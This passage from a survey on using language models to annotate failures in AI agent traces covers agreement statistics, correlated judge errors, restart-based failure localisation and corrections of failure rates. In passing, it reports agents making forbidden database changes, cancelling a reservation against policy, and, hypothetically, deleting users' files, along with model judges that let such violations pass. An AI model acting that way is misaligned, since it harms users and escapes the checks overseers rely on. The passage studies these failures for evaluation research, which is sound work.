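The scores measure performance on different tasks. MAST's annotator had to decide whether each category occurred anywhere in a trace. For *TRAIL*'s combined score, a model had to assign the right category to the right span. A model that found every category in a trace but placed each label one span too late would get a kappa of 1 on MAST's measure and 0% on *TRAIL*'s.

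People would also lose many points under *TRAIL*'s rule, which requires both the category and the location to match, because two people often choose different steps. Suppose a model found 77% of the human-marked categories, as MAST's annotator did, and placed them at the same step as a person 40.3% of the time, the rate at which two people agreed in *LongRCA Bench*. It would get both right in about 31% of cases. This is only an illustration, since the two percentages come from different collections.

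The human labels in *TRAIL* are also inconsistent about location, as Madvil and colleagues pointed out, so a model can't know which span the annotator will choose. Deshpande and colleagues did not publish a combined score for two people who labeled the same traces independently, so nobody knows whether a good human score would be 90% or 40%.

That still leaves a gap between 31% and 11%. *TRAIL* has more categories than MAST, and its longest trace was several times longer than Gemini 2.5 Pro could read at once. Results from the 2026 AdaMAST study suggest that the categories are difficult even for several models working together. The combined labels of four models matched those of *TRAIL*'s experts much better for broad areas than for specific categories.

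The two results from 2025 are compatible because a model may be accurate enough to count how many traces contain a broad type of failure, but not to identify which span an engineer should fix. Teams should test a model on the task they will use its labels for.

### A test for replacing an annotator

Comparing averages doesn't establish how closely a model must match a person before it can replace them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a formal rule for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The rule requires at least three people who have labeled the same items.

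The test leaves out one person at a time. On each trace, it measures how well the missing person's label matches the labels of the others, and how well the model's label matches them. The model wins the trace if it matches at least as well as the person, and the person wins if they match at least as well as the model. A tie therefore counts as a win for both. If ρ_model and ρ_person are the shares of traces that each of them wins, the test asks whether the data rule out

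ρ_model ≤ ρ_person − ε

Here ε is the disadvantage researchers will accept because the model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. If the data rule out the inequality, the model counts as beating that person. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the people, after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Suppose the test covers 100 traces and leaves out one of three experts. The expert matches the other two better than the model does on 18 traces, the model matches them better on 12, and they tie on 70. Ties count as wins for both, so the expert wins 88 traces and the model wins 82, a difference of 0.06 in win rate, with a standard error of about 0.055. If the limit ε is 0.2, the difference is 2.6 standard errors below it and the model beats the expert, but if ε is 0.1, the difference is only 0.7 standard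 errors below it and the model does not. Because the outcome depends on ε, researchers should choose its value before they see the labels.

Unlike a single kappa, the test compares the model and the person left out with the same reference, so neither gains from a majority that the other did not have. It also shows which people the model could replace. In *AlphaDiana*, the model agreed with B much better than with A, which the average kappa of 0.538 does not show.

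For rare failures, however, the suggested values of ε are far too large. The formal test isn't possible with two annotators, but the labels from *AlphaDiana* show the problem. An annotator who never marked an error, and so didn't need to read any traces, would agree with A on 623 of the 714 decisions (87.3%), while B agreed with A on 86.8%. That annotator would agree with B on 83.6%, about three percentage points less than A did. Both results are well within the allowed disadvantage of 20 points.

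The test allows other measures of agreement, so researchers can avoid this by treating all the labels for a trace as one set and measuring how much the sets overlap, for instance with the Jaccard index or MASI. An annotator who marks nothing then scores 0 on every trace where the others marked a failure, and a competent person would score higher on almost all of those traces. This also makes the trace the unit of the test, which is appropriate because decisions about the same trace are related. For a single rare category, researchers could restrict the test to traces that at least one person or the model marked.

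Sun and colleagues' data would already support such a test, because four experts and the model labeled the same 100 conversations. Leaving out each expert in turn would show, without new labeling, whether the model's apparent advantage on made-up facts holds against every expert or only against the least consistent ones.

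## Does agreement show that a label is correct?

The test for replacing an annotator, like the statistics described earlier, compares labels with other labels. It therefore measures reliability (whether annotators give the same answer) but not validity (whether that answer is true).

Two annotators can agree on a label that is wrong. Suppose an agent refunds an order after 20 days, but the written policy allows only 14. Both annotators remember the limit as 30 days, so they mark the trace as free of failures. If they apply the same wrong limit to a hundred traces, their kappa can still be 1.

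Disagreement is more informative than agreement because it sets a minimum error rate. If a yes-or-no question has one right answer and two annotators differ, exactly one of them is wrong. Two annotators who agree on 90% of such labels must therefore have an average error rate of at least 5%. The rate could be as high as 95%, because they could both be wrong on every label they agree on.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found a large gap between reliability and validity in 2,160 runs of customer-service agents. A model that judged the runs twice gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of them, but its verdicts matched the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, on only 56.2%. For example, the model passed a run in which the agent canceled a reservation against airline policy and the conversation ended politely.

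Human annotators confirmed 11 runs in which the agent made a forbidden change to the database. The model labeled 10 or 11 of them as passes, depending on what Im showed it. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred. A stronger model labeled 6 as passes. When its prompt included the policy document, it caught all 11 but also labeled most of the correct runs as failures.

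### Agreement between two models

The highest kappa between two models comes from Annotrace, a tool for labeling the steps of a trace. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models agreed on 20 of 22 answers (91%), with a kappa of 0.82. The answers came from only six runs, and one more disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.73. Users of the tool write their own questions. The paper's example question is whether a step was correct, with the options yes, no and irrelevant, which is much easier to answer than naming a failure.

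Agreement was lower in a larger study with real failure categories. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash label 1,821 runs on six kinds of task, each kind with its own list of categories.

| Task | Categories | Average steps | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jericho (text adventure games) | 6 | 95.8 | 0.297 |
| AlfWorld (household tasks) | 9 | 44.2 | 0.403 |
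| BabyAI (navigating a grid) | 9 | 106.8 | 0.230 |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 15 | 82.9 | 0.525 |
| Bundled Web Shopping | 7 | 6.0 | 0.641 |
| Group Travel Planning | 4 | 6.5 | 0.433 |

More categories did not mean less agreement. ScienceWorld has the most categories and the second-highest kappa, while the task with the fewest categories has a kappa that ranks in the middle. The study attributes the low kappas for Jericho and BabyAI to more complex lists of categories, but Jericho's list is one of the shorter ones.

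Overlap between categories probably affects agreement more than the number of categories does. In Jericho, a *loop* means repeating the same action in the same room without making progress, and *feedback blindness* means repeating an action after the game has rejected it. An agent that keeps pushing a locked door fits both definitions. Run length may also affect agreement, since the two lowest kappas come from the longest runs, but six tasks are too few to be sure.

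Even these kappas are probably higher than independent labeling would give. Both models received the same draft, which fixed rules had produced. The study also calculated kappa only for failures that both models labeled as central and placed at overlapping steps, so it excluded any failure that only one model found.

Agreement can also vary with the kind of category within a single list. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 labeled failed runs of agents that query databases. Kappa was 0.80 for failing before making a plan, but only 0.42 to 0.46 for choosing a wrong plan, selecting the wrong data and implementing the plan incorrectly. A trace directly shows that an agent did nothing, but labelers sometimes have to infer what an agent intended.

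In one run, an agent averaged the books' average ratings when it should have averaged all the individual ratings. Ma and colleagues call this a wrong plan. But if the agent had planned only to find the average rating for a decade, an annotator could reasonably blame the code.

The study's results depended on which model labeled the failures. GPT-5 attributed 57% of the wrong answers to implementation and 31% to planning, while GPT-5.4 attributed 44% and 42%. Implementation was the most common cause with both models, as the study points out, but only GPT-5's labels suggest that engineers should concentrate on it. One of the researchers also labeled 30 runs, and 20 of those labels matched GPT-5's exactly.

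### Errors that models share

Two models that learn from similar data may make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with models that chose the better of two responses. Across ten judges, built from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. They convert a correlation *ρ* among *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

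n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, this gives about 3.5.

More accurate models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose correctly 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the same formula, the three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

A second model's label can add little when both models tend to make the same errors. Suppose two models are each wrong on 8% of yes-or-no labels. If their errors were independent, fewer than 1% of the labels they agreed on would be wrong. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, the models would agree on about 94% of the items, and keeping only those labels would reduce the error rate from 8% to about 5%.

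Using models from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between strong models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, which is a reason to be cautious about the two OpenAI models in the database study.

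Some shared errors are systematic. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two models that graded answers to riddles shared about two thirds of their errors, and each rejected 25% to 29% of the valid answers that differed from the expected one. Model annotators could likewise mark an unusual but sensible approach in a trace as a failure. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of automatic judge agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. The possible reasons it lists include that the judges read literally and that the human raters disagreed with each other, so the judges were not necessarily wrong whenever they differed from the labels.

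Riddles and pairs of responses are much shorter than traces, so the size of the correlation may not be the same for traces. But models do make shared errors when they judge agents. Wang and colleagues call phone-agent runs that at least four of five judging methods misjudge "hard-core failures".

### When two models agree about a computer-use run

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model separately decided whether the agent had really failed, the benchmark's checker had rejected a correct result, the task was impossible, or the evidence was unclear. For real failures, each model also chose a category from a codebook adapted from MAST.

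The models disagreed about the verdict or the category in 74 runs and agreed completely in 76. Two groups of people then labeled all 74 disputed runs and a sample of 30 of the runs with complete agreement, without seeing the models' labels.

Dong and colleagues do not report how many labels the human groups changed in the 30 agreed runs, which could have shown how often two models are wrong together. Their other figures give a partial answer. Of the 104 runs that people reviewed, the models gave the same verdict in 93 and different verdicts in 11. Each human group disagreed with each model in 19 to 25 of the 104. The models disagreed with each other in at most 11 of those, so each group must have rejected a shared verdict at least 8 times. A similar calculation gives a maximum of 19, so each group rejected between 9% and 20% of the 93 shared verdicts.

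This range doesn't apply to all agreed labels. In most of the 93 runs the models had chosen different categories, so these runs were probably harder than average. The human groups disagreed with each other in 15 of the 104 runs, so some of the rejected verdicts may have been right. Still, the models agreed with each other on 89% of the verdicts and the human groups on 86%, while a model and a human group agreed on only 76% to 82%. The models and the people seem to have differed systematically, either because those on one side made the same mistakes or because the two sides understood the codebook differently.

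Nobody checked the other 46 runs, whose final labels come from the models alone. Even if the human groups had confirmed all 30 sampled labels, up to about 10% of the agreed labels could still plausibly be wrong.

### Failures that belong to the benchmark

According to the final labels, the benchmark, not the agent, was at fault in 23 of the 150 runs (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these the checker had rejected a correct result, and in 7 the task was broken. Another 5 runs remained unclear. The rate of benchmark faults ranged from none of 24 runs on WorkArena to 5 of 23 on each of WebArena and AssistantBench.

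One task asked for the computer's battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery information. In another run, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from the next. WebArena marked an agent as having failed even though it had correctly listed five book recommendations.

Annotators can agree on a wrong failure label because they often start from the benchmark's score. For the battery task, every annotator might agree that the agent gave up too early. Their kappa would be high, but the published totals would count a fault in the benchmark as a failure by the agent. A codebook can reduce this risk by including a category for runs in which the agent did nothing wrong.

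Missing evidence can also mislead every annotator at once. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 wrongly rejected results instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. Yet the kappa between their verdicts fell only from 0.71 to 0.60, which most papers would still call moderate agreement.

### Restarting the agent to test a label

Researchers can often test a label by rerunning the agent, without relying on another annotator's opinion. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* does this for a coding agent that attempted 150 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified eight times each. The study used failed runs from the 21 tasks on which the agent had succeeded two to six times, because an agent that always fails a task has no chance of success to lose.

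To test a point in a failed run, the researchers started a fresh copy of the software environment and repeated the recorded commands up to that point, checking that the output was the same. They then let the agent continue with its original history, its remaining steps and a new random seed. The share of continuations that solved the task is an estimate of *V*(*t*), the agent's chance of success after step *t*. The drop at step *t* is

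V(t − 1) − V(t)

A failed run ends with no chance of success, so the drops add up to the chance the agent had at the start. A negative drop means the agent partly recovered.

The researchers first ran eight continuations from every fifth step, or every tenth step late in the run. Where the estimate dropped sharply between two of these steps, they tested steps in between to narrow down where the drop occurred. They then increased the number of continuations to 32 on both sides of the largest drop. They treat the step with the largest drop as decisive. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' definition, this one does not require anyone to imagine a corrected run.

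In one run, the agent had to fix the spacing of subfigures in a plotting library. When the run was continued 32 times from the end of step 5, after the agent had read the relevant code, 9 continuations succeeded. At step 6, the agent wrongly concluded that the problem lay in a different part of the library and searched for that part. The search itself was harmless, but with that wrong conclusion in place, none of 32 continuations succeeded. Three models labeled step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, as the cause of the failure. OpenAI's o3 chose step 49, a test that passed, and a human annotator chose step 20.

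The table shows where all the labels fell. The first four models labeled 47 failed runs, while Claude and the human annotator labeled 30 of these. After the point of no return, the agent's chance of success was reliably below 15%.

| Annotator | Before the largest drop | At the drop | After it | After the point of no return | No mistake found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 1 |
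| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| OpenAI o3 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 17 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| Human | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

The first four models placed 7 of their 162 labels (4%) exactly at the largest drop, and the human annotator placed 2 of 23 (9%) there. The two GPT-6 models in the table came within three steps of it in 32% of the runs, and the human did so in 17%.

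The researchers also measured the agent's chance of success just before and just after the labeled steps, by running at least 16 continuations from each point. The measured chance did not fall at 107 of the 162 model labels and 5 of the 10 human labels they tested. The samples were too small to detect a small drop reliably, but the measured chance fell by 20 percentage points or more at only 9 of the model labels. Results for a second, weaker agent were similar.

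Agreement was a poor guide to these results. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer for 52 of the 57 runs, which included ten successful ones that the researchers had mixed in. GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed on only 21. But the two GPT-6 models each placed just 3 of their 46 labels at the largest drop and reported a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs.

The GPT-6 pair located the losses somewhat better than the other annotators did. On average, 16% of the lost chance of success fell within one step of their labels, compared with 14% for the human annotator and 4% for a randomly chosen step. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, agreed most with the other models' labels but ranked fourth on this measure.

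The measured drops may also be more useful than the labels for deciding when to restart an agent. The study estimates that restarting failing runs from scratch at the largest drop would raise the success rate on these tasks from 44% to 56%. Restarting at a model's label would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the models also flag successful runs. The comparison is biased toward the measured drops because it assumes that using them would never restart a run that was going to succeed.

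### Objections to the restart test

The method is expensive. The researchers needed an average of 331 continuations per run, 55 of them only to test the labels, whereas the models' labels for the entire set cost $53. About a quarter of the recorded runs also failed the replay check, usually because a command printed something different the second time. Agents that use live services would be harder to test because some of their actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The method therefore suits a small sample of traces better than a whole collection.

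Random variation limits the procedure's precision. In simulations based on the measured runs, the full procedure found the correct decisive step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. One reason is that in 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over many steps, with no single drop accounting for half of the loss. If the simulations are realistic, an annotator who always named the true step would match the measured one about 28% of the time, so the 4% and 9% should be compared with 28%, not 100%.

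Estimating a chance of success might take even more continuations for systems with several agents. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 such systems repeatedly and found that the same agents tended to interact each time, but the order of their calls changed.

Whether a label should coincide with a drop in the chance of success is also debatable. Suppose an agent is about to edit a file. In nine of ten continuations it would change the wrong function and fail, and in the tenth it would succeed. Its chance of success is 10% before the edit and zero after a wrong one, so the drop is only 10 percentage points, even though the wrong edit ruins the run. If the agent always made this mistake, there would be no drop. An engineer would particularly want to know about such a frequent mistake, so a label at a step with little or no drop may still be useful.

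The annotators also had a somewhat different task, which was to find the earliest thought or action that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point. In the plotting example, searching another part of the library at step 6 might have been a reasonable guess, even though this agent never recovered from it.

Finally, a drop does not identify the kind of failure. Agents were reading files or searching at 81% of the decisive steps and at 75% of all steps, so the type of action reveals little. Annotators who knew that the plotting run was lost at step 6 could still disagree whether to call it an unsupported assumption or a failure to consider alternatives.

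Researchers could test such categories by restarting the agent with a specific change. In the plotting run, they could resume after step 5 several times, requiring the agent in some restarts to find evidence for its diagnosis before acting on it, and in others to list other possible causes. If only the first instruction raised the success rate, that would support labeling the failure an unsupported assumption. *Executable Prefix Values* added nothing to the agent's history, so it did not test the choice of category.

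## Estimating failure rates from imperfect model labels

Restarting agents is practical only for a small sample of traces, so researchers who want to know how often each failure occurs still have to count labels. Missed failures lower the count and false alarms raise it, so the count can be right even when many labels are wrong. It can also be several times too high, especially for a rare failure.

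### How labeling errors change a failure rate

Let *p* be the true share of traces that contain a failure. A model annotator finds a share *s* of the real failures and correctly leaves unmarked a share *c* of the traces without the failure. Of all traces, it correctly marks *p·s* and wrongly marks (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). The rate a researcher would read off the labels is the sum:

q = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c)

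In the reconstructed test of MAST's model annotator, o1 found 10 of 13 failures and wrongly flagged 2 of the 71 cases without a failure, so *s* is about 0.77 and *c* is about 0.972. The table uses these values for failures of different frequencies.

| True rate | Rate according to the labels | Share of labels that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6% | 78% |
| 5% | 6.5% | 41% |
| 10% | 10.2% | 25% |
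| 30% | 25.0% | 8% |
| 50% | 39.9% | 4% |

If 100 of 1,000 traces contain the failure, the annotator finds 77 of them and adds 25 false alarms, for a total of 102. That total is close to the true count, although about a quarter of the labels are false. If only 10 traces contain the failure, the annotator finds about 8 and adds 28 false alarms. The published rate would then be 3.6% instead of 1%, and roughly four in five labels would be false.

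*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true failure rate at which false positives and false negatives cancel. For o1's error rates, it is 10.9%. Measured rates are too high when the true rate is below this point and too low when it is above, so a chart of them looks flatter than it should.

For a rare failure, *c* matters far more than *s*. If o1 found every real failure, the 3.6% would rise to 3.8%, whereas halving its false alarms would lower the rate to 2.2%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about content moderation. It adds that false alarms there are usually borderline cases, so an inflated rate can still reveal a worsening problem. This may also be true of some agent failures. For incomplete verification, for example, a false alarm could be a trace with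 a rather minimal check. But a researcher who publishes the rate needs to know how many traces fit the definition.

### Reversing the calculation

A researcher who knows *s* and *c* can solve the formula for *p*:

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the rare failure, it gives (0.0356 − 0.0282) / 0.741, or 1%, the true rate. It corrects only the rate, so someone still has to read the marked traces to find out which labels are false.

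The denominator, *s* + *c* − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for one that flags traces at the same rate whether or not they contain the failure. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates.

Estimates of the false-alarm rate are often poor because they rest on few human labels. Two false alarms in 71 cases are compatible with a false-alarm rate from 0.8% to 9.7%. Correcting the observed failure rate of 3.6% gives a true rate of 3.7% at the lower end of that range and a rate below zero at the upper end. With so few labels, we can't tell whether the failure never happens or happens in one trace in 27.

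Lee and colleagues compare the correction with using only hand labels from a random sample. They assume that the model has labeled a practically unlimited number of traces and that both methods use the same number of human labels. If *s* and *c* are equal, the correction can be more precise only when both are at least about 0.85. When both are 0.9, it is more precise only for true rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven models they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough for the correction to help, although a model was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. By their formula, the correction with o1's error rates would be slightly more precise than hand labels alone for a failure with a true rate of 10%, but its variance would be about five times as large for a failure with a true rate of 1%.

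The correction must also use error rates for the specific category. An earlier version of Cemri and colleagues' MAST paper gives each category's share of all failures, and these percentages are consistent with a total of 601 labels on slightly more than 200 traces. Only one of those labels is for ignoring another agent's input. At the pooled false-alarm rate of 2.8%, we would expect o1 to apply this label wrongly five or six times, so its false-alarm rate for this category is probably lower. Correcting this category with the pooled error rates would give an impossible failure rate of about −3%.

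### Error rates that change with the agent

Error rates measured on one agent may not apply to another. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive how far off the corrected rate will be. If a researcher uses *s* and *c* but the annotator's error rates for the new agent are really *s′* and *c′*, the corrected rate is wrong by

[p(s′ − s) + (1 − p)(c − c′)] / (s + c − 1)

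Suppose two agents both fail to verify their work in 30% of traces, but the second agent's traces are longer and the annotator finds only 40% of its failures, compared with 77% of the first agent's. Correcting both rates with the 77% figure gives 30% for the first agent and 15% for the second. The second agent appears to fail half as often only because the annotator misses more of its failures.

A drop of this size is realistic. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent traces with expert labels. Three model judges correctly labeled 84% to 88% of the successful runs as successes among the shortest third of traces, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Length may not be the only cause, since long traces probably come from harder tasks.

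Measuring separate error rates for each kind of trace would help, but it takes many human labels. Ameur and colleagues divided traces into 48 groups by length, task type and number of tool calls. With 600 human labels, only 21% of the traces they wanted to evaluate belonged to a group with at least five labeled successes and five labeled failures, compared with 80% with 4,800 labels.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured the problem on real coding agents. Three models judged whether patches from 35 agents fixed 250 software issues, and Li compared their verdicts with test results. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted 2% of one agent's failing patches and 69% of another's. All three judges tended to accept failing patches more often when they came from stronger agents, even when the patches were for the same issues.

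Li then compared 20 pairs of successive agent versions. Estimates of the difference in success rates from the judges' uncorrected verdicts were off by 3.8 percentage points on average. Correcting the new version's success rate with the judges' error rates on the old version raised the average error to 19.5 points. The judges' median error rates imply a J of about 0.2 to 0.4, so the correction multiplied any change in their error rates by roughly 2.5 to 5.

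Even the judges' uncorrected verdicts could be misleading. When one agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a new setup with more reasoning effort, its success rate on the tests changed by −0.4 points (interval −5.2 to 4.4), but verdicts from two of the judges showed significant improvements of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

These judges saw only the issue and the patch, and they judged success instead of naming a failure, so the errors could be smaller for annotators who read whole traces. But the problem is likely to recur as agents improve and their mistakes become harder to see. Teams often check a model annotator by rerunning it on a fixed set of old, human-labeled traces. Li points out that this can reveal a change in the annotator but not in the agents, because the traces stay the same.

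Applying the same judge error rates to two systems can reverse their ranking. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had models grade answers to exam questions. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but with shared error rates and Mistral Large as the judge, the corrected estimate put it 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and reporting the difference in J with an interval. This would have revealed the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the intervals included zero even though the shared correction produced a significant gap of 9 points between two models that were almost equally accurate.

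The same concern applies when researchers modify an agent and compare its failures before and after, as Cemri and colleagues did for ChatDev using o1's labels. One change added a step that checks the program against the task's goals. The extra checking in the trace could make the remaining gaps in verification easier or harder for o1 to detect, so some of the measured difference in failures may come from a shift in o1's error rates.

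Switching to another model annotator also changes the error rates, as when GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 attributed different numbers of database failures to planning. In Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, small models labeled whether medical chatbots advised patients to seek care. By one model's labels, this advice was more common when the patient's message lacked detail, but by another's it was less common. Both differences were statistically significant, and both models had labeled the same answers. A significance test accounts for chance in sampling the answers, but not for systematic errors in the labels.

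Highly accurate labels can still lead to wrong conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured how often conclusions drawn from model labels were wrong across 37 text-annotation tasks. In several tasks the risk was above 50% even though the labels had F1 scores above 0.93. None of the tasks involved agent traces, but labels that are wrong more often for one agent than for another would distort a comparison between them in the same way.

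### Correcting the rate with a random sample

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method in which a model labels every trace and a person labels a random sample. The researcher measures the difference between the failure rate based on the model's labels and the rate based on the person's labels in the sample, then adjusts the model-based rate for the rest of the collection by that difference. The method does not require stable error rates.

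Suppose a model labels 2,200 traces for incomplete verification. A human annotator labels 200 of them, drawn at random, without seeing the model's labels.

| | Human marked it | Human did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model marked it | 46 | 4 |
| Model did not | 14 | 136 |

The human marked 30% of the sample as failures and the model marked 25%, so the model's rate is 5 points too low. The model marked 520 of the other 2,000 traces, or 26%. The corrected estimate is 26% + 5% = 31%.

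The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(σ_d² / n + σ_m² / N)

Here σ_d² is the variance of the difference between the model's label and the human's, and *n* is the number of human-labeled traces. σ_m² is the variance of the model's labels on the other *N* traces. The two labels differ on 18 of the 200 traces, so σ_d² is 0.09 − 0.05² = 0.0875. The model marked 26% of the remaining traces, so σ_m² is 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.1924. The square root is 0.023, and the interval runs from 26.5% to 35.5%.

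The 200 human labels alone would give an estimated failure rate of 30%, with an interval from 23.6% to 36.4%. Without the model, the annotator would have to label about 390 traces, 190 more, to get the narrower interval. At *TRAIL*'s rate of 40 minutes per coding trace, using the model saves nearly 130 hours of reading.

The method works even if the model's mistakes follow a pattern nobody understands, but the sample must be a random draw from the traces that the estimate describes. Each new agent version therefore needs its own sample. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate is biased if failures are more common in the human-labeled set than in the full collection. The Rogan–Gladen correction does not have this problem as long as *s* and *c* stay the same, so it can use a set to which researchers have deliberately added failures. Still, drawing a random sample is usually easier than establishing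 that error rates have not changed. In simulations with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found errors of up to 24.5 points with the Rogan–Gladen correction and under 0.3 points with a related method that uses random human checks.

An inaccurate model can make the interval wider. With o1's error rates and a true failure rate of 1%, the basic method gives an interval about 1.7 times as wide as the one from human labels alone, because the model's false alarms add more variation than its labels remove. The PPI++ refinement gives the model's labels less weight when they are less informative. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as the most efficient estimator derived in the paper. With that weight, the model's labels would improve precision for this rare failure only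 as much as adding about a fifth more human labels.

Prediction-powered inference also treats the human labels as correct. If the two *AlphaDiana* annotators had each labeled the sample, the corrected error rates would be almost 30% higher overall with B's labels than with A's. The confidence interval does not account for this difference. Researchers should have at least two people label the sample and show how much the estimate depends on whose labels they use.

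### Finding examples to read

Labels that are mostly wrong can still help an engineer find examples of a failure. If the failure occurs in 1% of traces, the engineer would have to read about 100 random traces to find one case, but only about five of the traces that o1 marked. The engineer has to check each example before using it but doesn't need a random sample.

A collection of examples cannot show how common a failure is. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) searches for simulated users who make an agent fail at a task that the agent had completed with the benchmark's default user. Two judges labeled each case separately, and the researchers dropped cases on which the judges disagreed about the cause or type of failure. The study describes the remaining 139 pairs of runs as a diagnostic sample and rightly does not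 estimate a frequency from them.

### Ranking common failures

To decide what to fix first, a team needs the order of the failure rates more than their exact values. Labeling errors can reverse that order when they affect some categories more than others. Suppose incomplete verification occurs in 30% of traces and step repetition in 25%, and the annotator detects 60% of the incomplete verification cases and 90% of the step repetition cases. If it also wrongly flags each failure in 2.8% of the traces without it, the measured rates would be 20% for incomplete verification and about 25% for step repetition.

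A random sample of about 200 human-labeled traces is probably enough to separate common failures whose rates differ by ten points or more. The same sample can serve every category, since an annotator can label all of them in one reading of each trace. It will not reliably show that a failure with a 31% rate is more common than one with a 27% rate, so a report should treat them as tied.

### Comparing two agents

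Model judges can rank a varied group of agents fairly well. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 across 24 phone agents between the success rates given by a judge with 90.9% accuracy and those based on human labels. Two versions of the same agent are much harder to compare because the difference between their success rates may be smaller than the difference in the judge's errors on each version.

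For this comparison, people should label current traces from both agents on the same randomly chosen tasks, without knowing which agent produced each trace. In Li's simulations with AgentRewardBench, labeling both agents on 80 tasks gave an interval of about ±8 points for the difference in success rates. Adding the model judge's labels narrowed it to about ±7. On coding tasks, the judges narrowed the interval by only 5%. Model labels help less here than in estimating one agent's rate, because two agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, and the model has to label correctly the few on which they differ.

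The number of tasks needed depends mainly on how often the two agents differ. If, on a fifth of the tasks, a failure category appears in only one of the two traces, researchers need about 310 tasks, or 620 human-labeled traces, for an interval of ±5 points. The formula becomes unreliable with only 20 tasks, where Li's 95% intervals contained the true difference about 90% of the time.

### Reporting a rare and serious failure

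Suppose an agent deletes a user's files in 20 of 2,000 traces. A model annotator with o1's error rates would mark about 71 traces, 15 of them correctly, and miss the other 5 deletions. A person should read all 71, since they contain most of the deletions, and then a random sample of the unmarked traces to estimate how many the model missed.

If the person reads a random 300 of the 1,929 unmarked traces and finds no further case, the failure rate among unmarked traces is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. (By the "rule of three", the upper limit after *n* random traces without a failure is roughly 3/*n*.) The model then missed at most about 19 cases, so the total is between 15 and 34, or 0.8% to 1.7% of all traces. Reading 371 traces at random instead would probably turn up about four cases and give an interval of 0.3% to 2.7%.

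Researchers sometimes want to show that a failure is rarer than some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes a statistical test for this, which estimates a judge's error rates from human-labeled data and accounts for them when using the judge's other labels. Such tests need a judge with very few false alarms. If the limit is 1% and the judge wrongly flags 2.8% of traces without the failure, researchers would need about 4,200 such traces, labeled by humans, to estimate the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point.

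Reading 300 random traces and finding no failures would take less work, but it would support an upper limit of only about 1% on the failure rate. A limit of 0.1% requires 3,000 traces, or about 2,000 hours at 40 minutes each. These figures assume that the reader notices every failure. The two *MASIF* auditors each seem to have found well under half of the failures that the model had missed. If a reader overlooks half of the failures, 300 traces with none reported support a limit of only 2%, so a second person should read the same traces independently.
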